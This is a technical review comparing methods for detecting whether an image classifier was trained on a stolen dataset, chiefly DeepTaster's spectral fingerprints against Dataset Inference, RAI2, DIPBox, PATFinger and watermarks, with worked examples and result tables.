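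The explanation in the body is the most convincing, at least for the four distances in the comparison. A ResNet18 and a VGG16 have different layers of different sizes, so most neurons in one have no counterpart in the other. An investigator could still calculate DeepJudge's two other distances, which use only a model's outputs, for any two models with the same classes, but would probably clear the suspect anyway. One of these distances, the gap in accuracy on the same adversarial images, averaged 0.92 for CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts, above the threshold of 0.816. A different architecture is unlikely to reduce that gap.

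DeepTaster's 100% result on changed architectures therefore has no meaningful comparison. Another method that tries to detect the dataset would have been a more useful baseline.

### The comparison with membership inference

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, TrajectoryMIA, in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*. Park and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.52% for TrajectoryMIA and 98.26% for DeepTaster.

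Older membership tests rely on a model usually having a lower loss on images it was trained on, but a model also has a low loss on easy new images. Liu and colleagues try to distinguish training images from easy new ones by how the loss fell during training, since a model gets easy images right early and learns harder ones gradually.

An outsider doesn't have the suspect model's earlier states, so TrajectoryMIA approximates them. The investigator trains a new network to imitate the suspect model's outputs and saves a copy after each pass through the data. The investigator then calculates an image's loss on each saved copy and on the suspect model itself. A classifier uses this sequence of losses to judge whether the image was in the training set. It learned to do so from a *shadow model*, a stand-in whose training images are known because the investigator trained it.

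The test set contains equal numbers of training images and other images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 60.7%. Park and colleagues report almost the same figure in *DeepTaster*, so they seem to have run the method properly. The accuracy is low because individual training images are hard to identify.

DeepTaster's 98.26% is a theft image rate, the share of a stolen model's spectra that the classifier accepts. It corresponds to 283 of the 288 spectra from a single model, and it is at the top of the range for stolen models. Because the figure includes no benign models, a classifier that accepted every spectrum would score 100%, whereas a membership test that called every image a training image would score 50%.

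The two methods also differ in scope, since TrajectoryMIA classifies individual images and DeepTaster classifies whole models. A membership test that is about 60% accurate on single images can be more accurate on a dataset, because weak evidence from many images can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a test flags 61% of training images and 39% of others. Among 1,000 images from the protected dataset, it would flag about 610 if the suspect model had trained on them and about 390 if it had not. If the errors were independent, chance would typically move either count by only about 15. Errors on the same model are not fully independent, so the real separation would be smaller.

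Liu and colleagues give little weight to balanced accuracy. They prefer to measure the share of training images a test finds when it wrongly flags at most one in a thousand other images. By that measure, TrajectoryMIA found 1.5% of the training images for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the five older methods compared with it found at most 0.8%. False accusations matter at least as much in a dispute over a stolen dataset, but DeepTaster has no equivalent figure, because estimating a false positive rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of models that weren't trained on that dataset.

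A fair comparison would test DeepTaster and TrajectoryMIA on the same stolen and benign models and require one decision per model. TrajectoryMIA would need a rule for combining its per-image results, and the dataset owner would need some comparable images that were certainly not used to train the suspect model. However, TrajectoryMIA would need only the suspect model's output probabilities, not the gradients that DeepTaster requires.

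## Architectures, training changes and access limits that defeat the test

In the main experiments, every suspect model had one of the three architectures that the classifier was trained on. Park and colleagues also tested stolen models with two architectures that were not in its training data, ResNet101 (a 101-layer relative of ResNet18) and SqueezeNet (a compact network with far fewer weights), using CIFAR-10 as the protected dataset. Both models had a theft image rate of 0.0%, so the test failed to detect either one.

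For stolen CIFAR-10 models with the three familiar architectures, the average rates were between 85% and 95%. Park and colleagues give no standard deviations for the new experiment, so they seem to have trained only one model for each row, and two misses are too few to establish an exact failure rate. But the classifier accepted no spectra from either model, which is hard to attribute to chance and means that lowering the 50% criterion wouldn't help.

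Four benign models with the new architectures, trained on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, also had rates of 0.0%, and Park and colleagues count these as correct verdicts. But the stolen models had the same rate, so a rate of 0.0% for a ResNet101 is no evidence that the model is benign.

### Why a new architecture falls outside the boundary

The Deep SVDD classifier learned to place the victim models' spectra close to its centre, which made it insensitive to the differences between their three architectures, but training did not push it to disregard differences that were absent from those models.

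Suppose the centre is again at (0.50, 0.20) and the threshold is 0.0025. Suppose also that the first coordinate depends mainly on the dataset and the second mainly on the architecture. Training has brought all three familiar architectures close to 0.20 on the second coordinate, but a ResNet101 trained on the same photographs lands at (0.50, 0.30). Although its first coordinate matches the centre's exactly, its score is 0.10² = 0.01, four times the threshold, so the classifier rejects it.

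A real feature space has many more coordinates and may not separate the two influences so neatly. The stolen ResNet101's spectra may still have been closer to the centre than those of the benign ones, in which case a separate threshold for that architecture could make the test work. Park and colleagues report only the share of matches for these models, not the scores, so their results don't rule this out.

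A one-class classifier labels any unfamiliar model as not trained on the stolen dataset. This protects honest developers who use unusual architectures, but also any thief who uses one.

According to the abstract of the first version, DeepTaster detects theft "even when a suspect model's architecture differs from a victim model's", but this result narrows that claim. In the successful experiments, the suspect model always shared an architecture with one of the three victim models but not with the other two. These experiments support only the weaker claim that one classifier can cover several architectures chosen in advance. Park and colleagues could have tested the stronger claim with their existing models by training the classifier on two architectures and testing it on the third.

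Other methods for auditing datasets may have similar blind spots. Du and colleagues found that 13 of the studies they surveyed used ResNet-18, and that no other model appeared in more than five.

### Traces of the architecture in the perturbations

Park and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the perturbations depend on the architecture as well as on the dataset. Good independent evidence supports this.

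Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained a small network to infer a model's design from its adversarial perturbations. One test used 27 versions of ResNet9, all trained on CIFAR-10, that differed in filter width, activation function (the non-linear step after each layer's sums) and the share of weights removed by pruning. From FGSM perturbations, the network identified these properties with an average accuracy of 97%, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 79% when the input was the whole adversarial image, which supports DeepTaster's step of subtracting the seed image.

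Yao and colleagues tested their network on new images but the same 27 models, so it may have learned to recognise individual models rather than their properties. Either way, the models' perturbations were easy to tell apart even though all 27 models were trained on the same dataset.

Some of these traces come from a network's stride, which is how far a filter moves at each step. Many networks use a stride of two pixels instead of one to save computation. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed outputs is −1 at one pixel in each block of four and +1 at the others. In a Fourier spectrum, this pattern gives four equally strong points: the flat component, and the finest possible waves running across, down and in both directions at once. Training sets the weights,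 which determine how strong the points are, but the stride determines their positions.

A real network adds up the effects of many filters, so the pattern is fainter. The pattern also can't fully explain why the classifier rejected ResNet101, because ResNet18 and ResNet101 normally begin with the same stride-2 layer.

Filter size also affects adversarial perturbations. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained several designs on CIFAR-10 and found that small sliding filters led to perturbations with more energy at high frequencies. Their explanation is that, mathematically, a filter covering only a few pixels can't respond to just a narrow range of frequencies. Vision transformers, which don't slide filters across the image, had perturbations with more low-frequency energy than a ResNet18 with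 similar accuracy.

Ortega Caro and colleagues didn't find the small-filter effect on MNIST, which has no useful fine detail for the filters to pick up. An architecture's contribution to the spectrum therefore depends on the dataset, so an owner can't measure it on one dataset and subtract it on another.

Researchers disagree on whether adversarial perturbations have lower frequencies for convolutional networks or for transformers. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports that perturbations were mostly at high frequencies when attacking a ResNet50 and at low frequencies when attacking the other models. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports perturbations concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet-50 and spread over almost the whole spectrum for a transformer. In both papers the spectrum depends on the architecture,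 and the conflict between them may be because they use different attacks.

An architecture biases a network towards certain features even before training. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) identified the directions along which each architecture most easily separates classes. They could compute these directions from networks with random weights, and call them a "signature" of the architecture. In one experiment, they created many artificial datasets, each with a single frequency that identified the class. Even a large DenseNet generalised to new examples for only a few of these frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the preferred directions also influenced which features the trained networks used.

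### Adding architectures to the classifier

As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose training the classifier on more architectures. They tried this once, with Tiny-ImageNet as the protected dataset and AlexNet as a fourth architecture. They present the experiment as a test on a large network, although AlexNet has fewer than half as many weights as VGG16.

The twelve suspects were the four victim models themselves and eight benign models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise an AlexNet that a thief had trained separately. The table gives the published "theft image rate" for each suspect, in percent.

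| Architecture | Tiny-ImageNet (stolen) | CIFAR-10 (benign) | MNIST (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.83 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 94.10 | 75.69 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 93.06 | 71.53 | 100 |
| DenseNet161 | 94.79 | 74.31 | 76.39 |

Park and colleagues mark all twelve verdicts as correct. If the figures are theft image rates, this is wrong, because all eight benign models are far above 50% and the rule would classify them all as stolen. The classifier would also label spectra from benign AlexNets as theft images more often than spectra from the stolen AlexNet.

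The column may instead show the percentage of each model's spectra that the classifier judged correctly. For a benign model, 100 would then mean that the classifier rejected every spectrum, and 71.53 that it wrongly accepted 28.47% of them. All twelve verdicts would be correct. The accompanying text supports this reading because it presents rates above 95% for both stolen and benign AlexNets as evidence that the method works, which makes sense only if a high figure is good for a benign model.

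Even on this reading, adding AlexNet may have made the classifier worse. It would have accepted between 24% and 28% of the spectra from benign CIFAR-10 models with the three older architectures, compared with averages of between 4% and 11% for the same kinds of model in the main experiment, which didn't include AlexNet. One run can't establish that the classifier got worse, since the rates vary a lot between repetitions. But it is plausible, because the classifier has to ignore more of the differences between spectra to bring four architectures close to one centre, and some of those differences may be the ones that distinguish datasets.

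An investigator with white-box access can see the suspect's architecture, so the owner doesn't have to guess it in advance and could train new victim and benign models with exactly that design, then rebuild the classifier. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that the copies should match in details such as filter width and activation function. The owner could no longer prepare the classifier before finding a suspect, and would have to train several more models for each case. Park and colleagues don't report trying this for ResNet101 or SqueezeNet, though it would have been the obvious next experiment.

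### Adversarial training

A change in training can hide the pattern even when the architecture is familiar. Adversarial training, for example, adds adversarial images to the training set. Park and colleagues trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of FGSM images, ten for each proportion.

| Adversarial images, as a share of the dataset | Average theft image rate | Copy detection rate |
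|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 90% |
| 3% | 67% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% | 60% |
| 7% | 55% | 60% |
| 9% | 43% | 60% |

The fall in detections from nine in ten to six in ten is weak evidence by itself. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time. The theft image rates are stronger evidence, because they fall at every step and the total drop of 32 points is nearly three times its standard error.

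The table has no row for models trained without adversarial images. The closest comparison is the ResNet18 models trained on nine tenths of CIFAR-10, which had an average rate of 79% and a detection rate of 90%. The models trained with 1% adversarial images had similar rates, so the first row may show no effect.

Park and colleagues attribute the decline to DeepTaster's reliance on adversarial examples to trace the decision boundary. They argue that once a model has trained on new adversarial examples, the existing ones no longer reflect its boundary well. That would explain a decline in a test that reuses a fixed set of images, but DeepTaster computes new perturbations on each suspect model, so they should reflect its current boundary. A better explanation is that adversarial training changes the boundary, and with it the spectrum, until the classifier no longer recognises the spectrum.

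Other studies support this. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations of an adversarially trained network had more of their energy at low frequencies. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), such perturbations also tend to target general features that many models share, so they would carry less information about any one model. Yao and colleagues found the designs of adversarially trained models harder to infer. They suggest weaker gradients as the reason, but weakness alone shouldn't affect DeepTaster, since FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

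Surprisingly little adversarial training was needed. The added images used a step size of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level and far smaller than the step DeepTaster uses for its own perturbations. The experiment is worth repeating with a proper control before anyone relies on the exact figures.

For future work, Park and colleagues suggest adversarially training the victim models too. As with the remedy for new architectures, the owner would have to anticipate what the suspect's developer did. The developer may have used adversarial training without meaning to hide anything, since it is a standard defence. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that deliberate evasion succeeded against all eleven dataset-verification methods they tested, which did not include DeepTaster.

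### Working without gradients

Unless the competitor has published the model's weights, an investigator needs the competitor's cooperation, or perhaps a court order, to get the gradients for FGSM.

In principle, an investigator can estimate a gradient from a model's outputs. The simplest method changes one value of the image at a time and measures how much the loss changes:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x)] / h

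Here J(x) is the loss for image x, h is a small number, and x + h·eᵢ is the same image with only its i-th value increased by h. If the loss rises from 2.300 to 2.302 when one value increases by 0.01, the estimated gradient is 0.2, so FGSM would increase that value.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this method takes about 150,000 queries per image, or about 43 million for the 288 images in DeepTaster's test. At 100 queries per second, they would take five days, and the competitor would probably notice. Images 32 pixels square would need only about 885,000 queries in total, but DeepTaster barely works at that size.

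The service would also have to return detailed probabilities. If it returns only the winning label, a tiny change to one value will almost never alter that label, so the estimated gradient will be zero nearly everywhere. Rounded probabilities can cause the same problem.

Some more efficient estimators move the whole image a little way in a random direction, measure the change in loss, and combine the results from many such directions. Yao and colleagues tested two methods based on estimated gradients, NES and ZO-signSGD. Their network identified the properties of the 27 ResNet9 models from the resulting perturbations with accuracies of 83% and 85%, compared with 97% for FGSM, which shows that much of the information about the model survives. The accuracy was only 44% for an attack based on random search, which doesn't estimate the gradient.

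Park and colleagues didn't test DeepTaster with estimated gradients, and its existing classifier would probably fail on perturbations made from them. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a network to recognise which of five attacks had produced a perturbation and, for four of them, at which of four strengths. It was right 99.4% of the time. If perturbations from different attacks are this easy to tell apart, DeepTaster's classifier, which was trained only on FGSM spectra, could reject spectra from estimated gradients as unfamiliar, just as it rejected those from ResNet101.

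The owner could avoid that mismatch by using the same estimator on the victim models and training the classifier on the results. Yao and colleagues found that what their network learned from one attack carried over best to similar attacks, for example between NES and ZO-signSGD. Before querying the competitor's model, the owner could try this on their own models to see how few queries per image still give a usable spectrum.

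## Other tests that leave the dataset unchanged

Several other tests need only the suspect model's answers, so an owner who can query the model can run them without its gradients. Like DeepTaster, they work on a dataset that the owner didn't mark before the theft. But they measure different things, so a positive result doesn't mean the same thing in each test.

### Memory of individual images

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) is based on the observation that training pushes the images it uses away from the decision boundary. If a photograph of a frog is in the training set, training adjusts the weights until the model classifies it as a frog by a wide margin. A frog photograph outside the training set has no influence on the weights, so on average it lies slightly closer to the boundary. The owner can therefore test a suspect model by comparing how far from its boundary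 the owner's private images lie with the distance for similar images that were not used to train it.

The test has three steps.

1. For each image, the owner measures the distance to the suspect model's boundary in 30 different ways.
2. A small neural network, the *confidence regressor*, turns the 30 distances into one score. The owner trains it beforehand on distances measured in the victim model, so that private images score low and unseen images score high.
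3. A t-test, which compares two averages, shows whether the private images score lower than the unseen ones by more than chance would explain.

With black-box access, the owner measures the distances with Blind Walk, which moves the image in a random direction, step by step, until the model's label changes or 50 steps have passed. Thirty walks give 30 distances. Maini and colleagues report that testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries. Estimating the gradients for DeepTaster one value at a time would take about 43 million. With white-box access, the owner can use MinGD, which follows the gradient to find the nearest point in each target class.

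Blind Walk usually gave clearer results than MinGD, although MinGD finds the nearest boundary more accurately. Maini and colleagues suspect this is because adversarial examples exist very close to training images too, which makes the shortest distance to the boundary a poor measure of an image's typical distance from it. A random walk mostly misses these examples. If this explanation is right, it is also a reason to doubt that DeepTaster's gradient-based perturbations reveal which images a model trained on.

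The t-test divides the gap between the two average scores by the variation to be expected from chance:

t = (ū − p̄) / √(s_u²/n + s_p²/n)

Here p̄ and ū are the average scores of n private and n unseen images, and s_p and s_u are the standard deviations. Suppose the averages are −0.5 and 0.3, and both standard deviations are 0.6. With ten images in each group, t is about 3, and the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap, is about 0.4%. With 40 images in each group, t is about 6, and the p-value is below one in a million.

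The owner chooses a limit in advance, such as 1%, and concludes that the data was stolen if the p-value falls below it. Any other result is inconclusive, so the test can never show that a model is innocent. DeepTaster has no such limit on its error rate. But the owner's limit covers only errors due to chance in which images were drawn. If the private images differ from the unseen ones in some other way, the test can flag an innocent model, as later researchers found.

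### Why the test combines many images

Maini and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a test on many images can succeed where a test on one image fails. In their example, each image has 100 values that determine its class and 900 that contain only noise, and the model learns from 50,000 images. Training adds a little of each image's noise to the weights, so training images lie farther from the boundary than new ones by 900σ² on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. But the distance varies between images with a standard deviation of about 6,700σ², so a test on one image is right only about 53% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 images removes nearly all of this variation, so the test is practically never wrong.

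The proof averages over the whole training set, but an owner wants to reveal as few private images as possible. By the same formulas, a test with 50 private and 50 unseen images would be right only about 63% of the time. The test performed much better in the experiments, so real networks evidently memorize their training images far more strongly than this linear model does.

### The original results

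The main victim model was a large network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives approximate p-values for tests with ten private images.

| Suspect model | Blind Walk (labels only) | MinGD (gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Victim model, fine-tuned | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Different architecture, trained on the stolen data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained on the stolen data to imitate the victim model | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
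| Trained on other images, using the victim model's answers | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Trained on synthetic images to imitate the victim model | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

The third row is the case of the company and its competitor. DeepTaster accepted no spectra from stolen models with architectures that were new to its classifier. Dataset Inference detected such a model from its labels alone, with a regressor trained on a single victim model. It also detected models with two further architectures trained on ImageNet, though that experiment had no innocent model as a control. The test did worse on CIFAR-100, where Blind Walk gave p-values of about 0.1 for models trained on the victim model's answers.

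These p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times on randomly drawn images and combined the results with a harmonic mean, which the smallest values dominate. If 99 repetitions gave a p-value of 0.5 and one gave 0.0001, the combined value would be just under 0.01. An owner who presents ten images once gets a single p-value, which could be much larger.

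Another experiment used suspect models trained on a mix of stolen images and legitimately obtained ones of the same kind, a case that Park and colleagues didn't test. The training data combined a large collection of house-number photographs with a varying share of the owner's photographs. The p-value was 0.31 when none of the owner's photographs were included and below 0.01 when 30% or more of them were.

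That result illustrates Dataset Inference's main advantage over spectral fingerprints. DeepTaster compares perturbations from different models, so any difference between their training sets can affect the verdict, including the size and colour of the images. Dataset Inference instead compares one model's responses to two groups of images. If both groups have the same format and subject matter, those factors can't explain a gap between the responses, and the model has probably memorized particular images. However, the owner needs comparable images that the suspect model was certainly not trained on, and has to show some private images to whoever runs the model.

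### Estimating how much was stolen

Dong, Li and colleagues, in *RAI2*, a paper from 2023, estimate how much of the protected dataset a suspect model learned from. They define the overlap as

s = |V ∩ A| / |V|

where V is the owner's dataset and A is the suspect's. If the competitor used 20,000 of the company's 50,000 photographs, s is 0.4, however many other photographs the competitor added.

The estimate relies on the fact that two models tend to give similar, confident answers on images that both have trained on. They differ more on images that only one has trained on. If the owner sends the suspect model a random sample of the protected dataset, the expected difference between its outputs and the victim model's is

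d = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Here a is the average difference on images the suspect trained on, and b is the average on the rest. If a is 0.05, b is 0.25 and the measured difference is 0.15, then s is 0.5.

The owner trains models with known overlaps, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and records how far each one's outputs are from the victim model's. For image classifiers, 100 of the owner's images are enough. The owner then sends the same images to the suspect and finds the recorded distance closest to the suspect's. To reduce computation, the owner can train only the 0% and 100% models and combine their outputs to approximate the others.

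Dong and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to test the method. On Tiny-ImageNet, its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the true overlap about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish wholesale theft from no theft, but too coarse for a small estimate to be good evidence of theft. On CIFAR-10, for example, VGG13 models trained on none of the owner's images best matched an overlap of 20%.

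The estimate is less accurate when the suspect model generalises well, because such a model is confident even on images it has never seen. When Dong and colleagues used an advanced training method on Tiny-ImageNet, the estimate was off by at least 20 points in up to 63% of cases. They report that the error makes small overlaps look larger than they are, so honest competitors with unusually good models are most at risk of false accusation. Dong and colleagues, however, discuss the problem as a resource-intensive way for a thief to escape detection.

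A similarity test alone doesn't show who copied whom, so a thief could run the same test on the owner's model and accuse the owner. In *RAI2*, Dong and colleagues therefore also have the owner register the dataset with a trusted third party, using a cryptographic commitment, which is a record that nobody can read until the owner opens it and nobody can alter once it is made. In a dispute, whoever registered first wins. Registration leaves the dataset unchanged, but the owner has to do it before the theft.

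### Altered and regenerated datasets

A thief who expects an audit may change the dataset first. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this regeneration in *DIPBox* and study three forms. The thief can alter every image, for instance by blurring it, or mix some of the stolen images with others. The thief can also train an image generator on the stolen data and keep only its output, so the new dataset may contain no stolen images.

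DIPBox has four measures, and the investigator uses whichever ones the available access allows.

- *Output distance* is the average difference between the victim and suspect models' outputs on 1,000 of the owner's images, chosen because the victim model has a high loss on them.
- *Gradient distance* compares how strongly each of those images would change the two models' weights if training continued. It requires white-box access.
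- *Sample distance* is the share of the owner's images that have a near-copy in a sample of the suspect dataset. Despite its name, a higher value means more similarity.
- *Distribution distance* passes samples of both datasets through 1,000 small networks with random weights and compares the average outputs.

The last two require part of the suspect dataset, such as a seller's free online preview. For every measure except sample distance, the investigator calculates the distance to several independent datasets and sets the threshold at 90% of the smallest distance. If the output or gradient distance falls below its threshold, the verdict is an altered or mixed copy. If neither does but the distribution distance falls below its threshold, the verdict is a generated copy.

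Dong and colleagues built 320 regenerated datasets from 16 originals and trained 590 models. They compared DIPBox with earlier methods on 77 regenerated versions of CIFAR-10 and FairFace, a collection of face photographs. The table combines the detections for both datasets. The data-use audit is the strongest watermark they tested.

| Method | Altered images (40) | Mixed datasets (17) | Generated images (20) | All (77) |
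|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Inference | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| RAI2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Data-use audit | 33 | 15 | 0 | 48 |
| DIPBox | 40 | 17 | 20 | 77 |

The comparison favours DIPBox in two ways. DIPBox could use a sample of the suspect dataset, while the other methods had only the model. Access to the sample matters most for generated images, where DIPBox's output and gradient distances often failed. RAI2 was also at a disadvantage on mixed datasets, because its estimate counted as a detection only if it was above 50%. Some of these datasets contained as little as 20% of the owner's images, so even a perfect estimate of the overlap could count as a miss.

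The poor result for Dataset Inference is harder to explain. Maini and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and detected nearly every kind of theft, but their thieves trained on unaltered images. Mixing alone shouldn't defeat the test, since the test worked on house numbers.

The table contains no innocent models, so it doesn't show how often any method wrongly flags one. In their other experiments, Dong and colleagues chose innocent datasets that cover the same task but come from different sources. They reason that a thief who could get data from the same distribution would not need to regenerate the stolen data. They therefore recommend DIPBox for exclusive or scarce data, where a coincidental match is unlikely.

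This restriction matters because the margin between innocent datasets and copies was small for CIFAR-10. The closest innocent dataset, a selection of ImageNet photographs, had a distribution distance of 1.65, while the threshold was 1.49 and one generated copy had a distance of 1.47. A carefully assembled collection of similar photographs could easily fall below the threshold and be mistaken for a copy.

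A thief who knows how DIPBox works can also evade it. When the investigator could examine only the model, the thief could get a verdict of independence by removing the 30% of face photographs with the highest loss. The thief's model then kept 84% of the victim model's accuracy. Removing only 10% kept 87%, but the test still detected the theft. The distribution distance failed when the preview showed only one class.

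Dong and colleagues also looked for real cases of copying in eight collections of brain scans on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and found that several shared exact duplicates. One collection had a licence that forbids derivative works, and many of its images also appeared in other collections with looser terms or no licence. But its owner had uploaded it after the others, so it may be the copy. A registration system like the one in *RAI2* could help settle such cases.

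### Perturbations for captioned images

*PATFinger* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is closest to DeepTaster's approach because it also uses adversarial perturbations as evidence about the training data. It protects datasets of captioned images. The suspect models are vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with text, so the owner can't rely on boundaries between a fixed set of classes.

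The owner trains a generator to produce one perturbation that makes a model match every image of a chosen class, such as dogs, with another class, such as buses. The owner then fine-tunes a surrogate model on the protected dataset and adjusts a short text prompt until the surrogate matches the altered dog images with the description of a bus. The perturbation and the prompt together form the fingerprint. If a suspect model also matches the altered dog images with buses, the owner concludes that it was trained on the protected dataset.

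Across four public datasets, models fine-tuned on the protected dataset gave the expected match as their first choice 94% to 98% of the time, while models that had not trained on it almost never did. When the thief had randomly discarded 80% of the dataset, the expected match was still among the model's top five choices about 45% of the time.

In these tests, however, the suspect had the same architecture as the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also tried the fingerprints on other architectures, with COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, as the protected dataset. The first-choice rate fell to between 55% and 67% for the best surrogate, and to as little as 21% for another. They give no rates for innocent models in this experiment, so it's unclear how strong the evidence of theft would be at a rate of 21%.

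Like DeepTaster, PATFinger has trouble with unfamiliar architectures. The cause may be different, because PATFinger reuses one fixed perturbation, which may not transfer to the new model. But reusing it requires no gradients, so an owner can test a commercial service.

### What a watermark would add

All of these tests depend on traces left by ordinary training, whereas a watermark lets the owner choose the trace. Du and colleagues compared existing auditing methods under the same conditions, training ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of celebrity faces. They added complications that an auditor might meet in practice, including data augmentation, further training on clean data and noise in the model's outputs.

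The watermarks that link a visible trigger to a fixed label remained detectable in every scenario, even when differentially private training had badly damaged the model's accuracy. Such training adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any one example. A test like Dataset Inference relies on the model's memory of individual examples, which this noise suppresses. Maini and colleagues expect Dataset Inference to still work under moderate noise because it combines many images, but they leave this to future work.

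Watermarks have their own drawbacks. *PATFinger* reports that a model fine-tuned on unmodified captioned images ranked the right caption first 38.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% to 36.3% for models fine-tuned on three watermarked versions. Du and colleagues warn that a trigger with a false label is easy for a thief to spot and remove. If the thief doesn't remove it, anyone who discovers it can use it to manipulate the model's predictions. Adding a watermark also doesn't help if someone has already stolen the dataset.

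### Why model fingerprints give the opposite answer

Fingerprints that protect a model instead of a dataset, such as *LiteGuard*, treat a network trained from scratch on the stolen photographs as independent of the protected model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a dataset fingerprint must instead give similar results for two models trained on the same dataset.

A negative result from a model fingerprint therefore does not rule out data theft. A positive result shows that the suspect model was derived from the company's model. That is a different offence, although the company's data would then have contributed indirectly.

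The table summarises what each test measures, what the investigator needs from the suspect, and how far a positive result goes by itself.

| Test | What it measures | Access to the suspect | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTaster | Frequency patterns in new adversarial perturbations | Gradients | The perturbations resemble those of the victim models |
| Dataset Inference | Distances of private and unseen images from the boundary | Labels, or gradients for MinGD | The model treats the owner's images differently from the unseen ones |
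| RAI2 | Differences between the suspect's and victim's outputs | Output probabilities | The outputs fit a certain overlap with the protected dataset, give or take 20 points or more |
| DIPBox | Differences in outputs and gradients, near-copies, and distance between distributions | Output probabilities, gradients or a sample of the dataset | The suspect is closer to the protected dataset than the independent datasets used for comparison |
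| PATFinger | Response to a fixed perturbation and prompt | Results of matching images with text | The model responds like a surrogate fine-tuned on the protected dataset |
| Model fingerprints | Resemblance to one particular model | Usually outputs | The suspect derives from that model |

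## Telling stolen data from similar data

Suppose another competitor, without ever accessing the company's files, hired photographers to take 50,000 pictures of the same ten kinds of object and trained a ResNet18 on them. The company obtains this model, computes 288 adversarial DFT images and counts the matches.

The honest rival is safe only if the spectra reflect the particular photographs and not just the distribution they came from.

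### The choice of benign models

The experiments in *DeepTaster* can't settle this, because none of the benign models resembles the rival's.

| Protected dataset | Datasets used to train the benign models |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10, MNIST |

The closest control for CIFAR-10 is ImageNet, which also contains animals and vehicles, but has 1,000 classes and a much higher resolution. The CIFAR-10 classifier accepted on average between 0.1% and 7% of the spectra from ImageNet models. This shows that it can tell CIFAR-10 from a very different photograph collection, but not whether it could tell it from another collection of the same ten classes at the same size.

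Park and colleagues don't explain why they left ImageNet models out of the Tiny-ImageNet test, the only pairing in which the datasets overlap. They may have found such models hard to label as theft or not, since Tiny-ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, and a model trained on ImageNet has probably learned from larger versions of the protected images. A low theft image rate for these models would mean that DeepTaster can miss a model that learned from the protected pictures at another size, while a high rate would mean that it recognises something other than resolution.

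The other half of Tiny-ImageNet would have been an even better control. To save computing time, the researchers used only 100 of its 200 classes. The remaining 100 have the same source, format and number of images per class. If the classifier had accepted models trained on those classes, it would have been responding to features common to all of Tiny-ImageNet rather than to anything specific to the protected half.

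The choice of controls matters because an overall false positive rate can hide a high rate among the most similar cases. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed this for tests of whether a single image was in a training set. They used images that a model had not trained on but that closely resembled its training images. They took these from other public collections, generated them, or altered an unrelated image until the model's internal representation of it was similar to that of a training image. The false positive rate on these images was up to several thousand times the rate for the dataset as a whole.

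Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. In DNA analysis, the probability of a chance match depends on the suspect's population, so analysts calculate it for that population. Earlier studies of firearm examiners always included the gun that fired the ammunition among the candidates. In a later study without that guarantee, the error rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5%. DeepTaster's main tests have a similar weakness, because every suspect model was trained on one of four well-known datasets.

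### A closer control for Dataset Inference

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the missing comparison on Dataset Inference, which tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's images differently from similar unseen ones. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, they argue that the method can't reliably tell apart two models trained on different samples from the same distribution.

Their argument starts from Maini and colleagues' linear model, in which every image contains D values of pure noise. More noise values make theft easier to detect, but when the informative part of each image is weak, they also ruin the model. In an example by Szyller and colleagues, accuracy is at most 62% with 1,000 noise values and can reach 99.9% with ten. A useful model of this kind therefore has few noise values and leaves only a faint trace of its training images. The probability of accusing an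 innocent model is then

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where m is the number of training images, k is the number the owner reveals for the test, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, the probability is 49% if the owner reveals ten images and 31% for 10,000. Even revealing all 50,000 leaves it at 13%.

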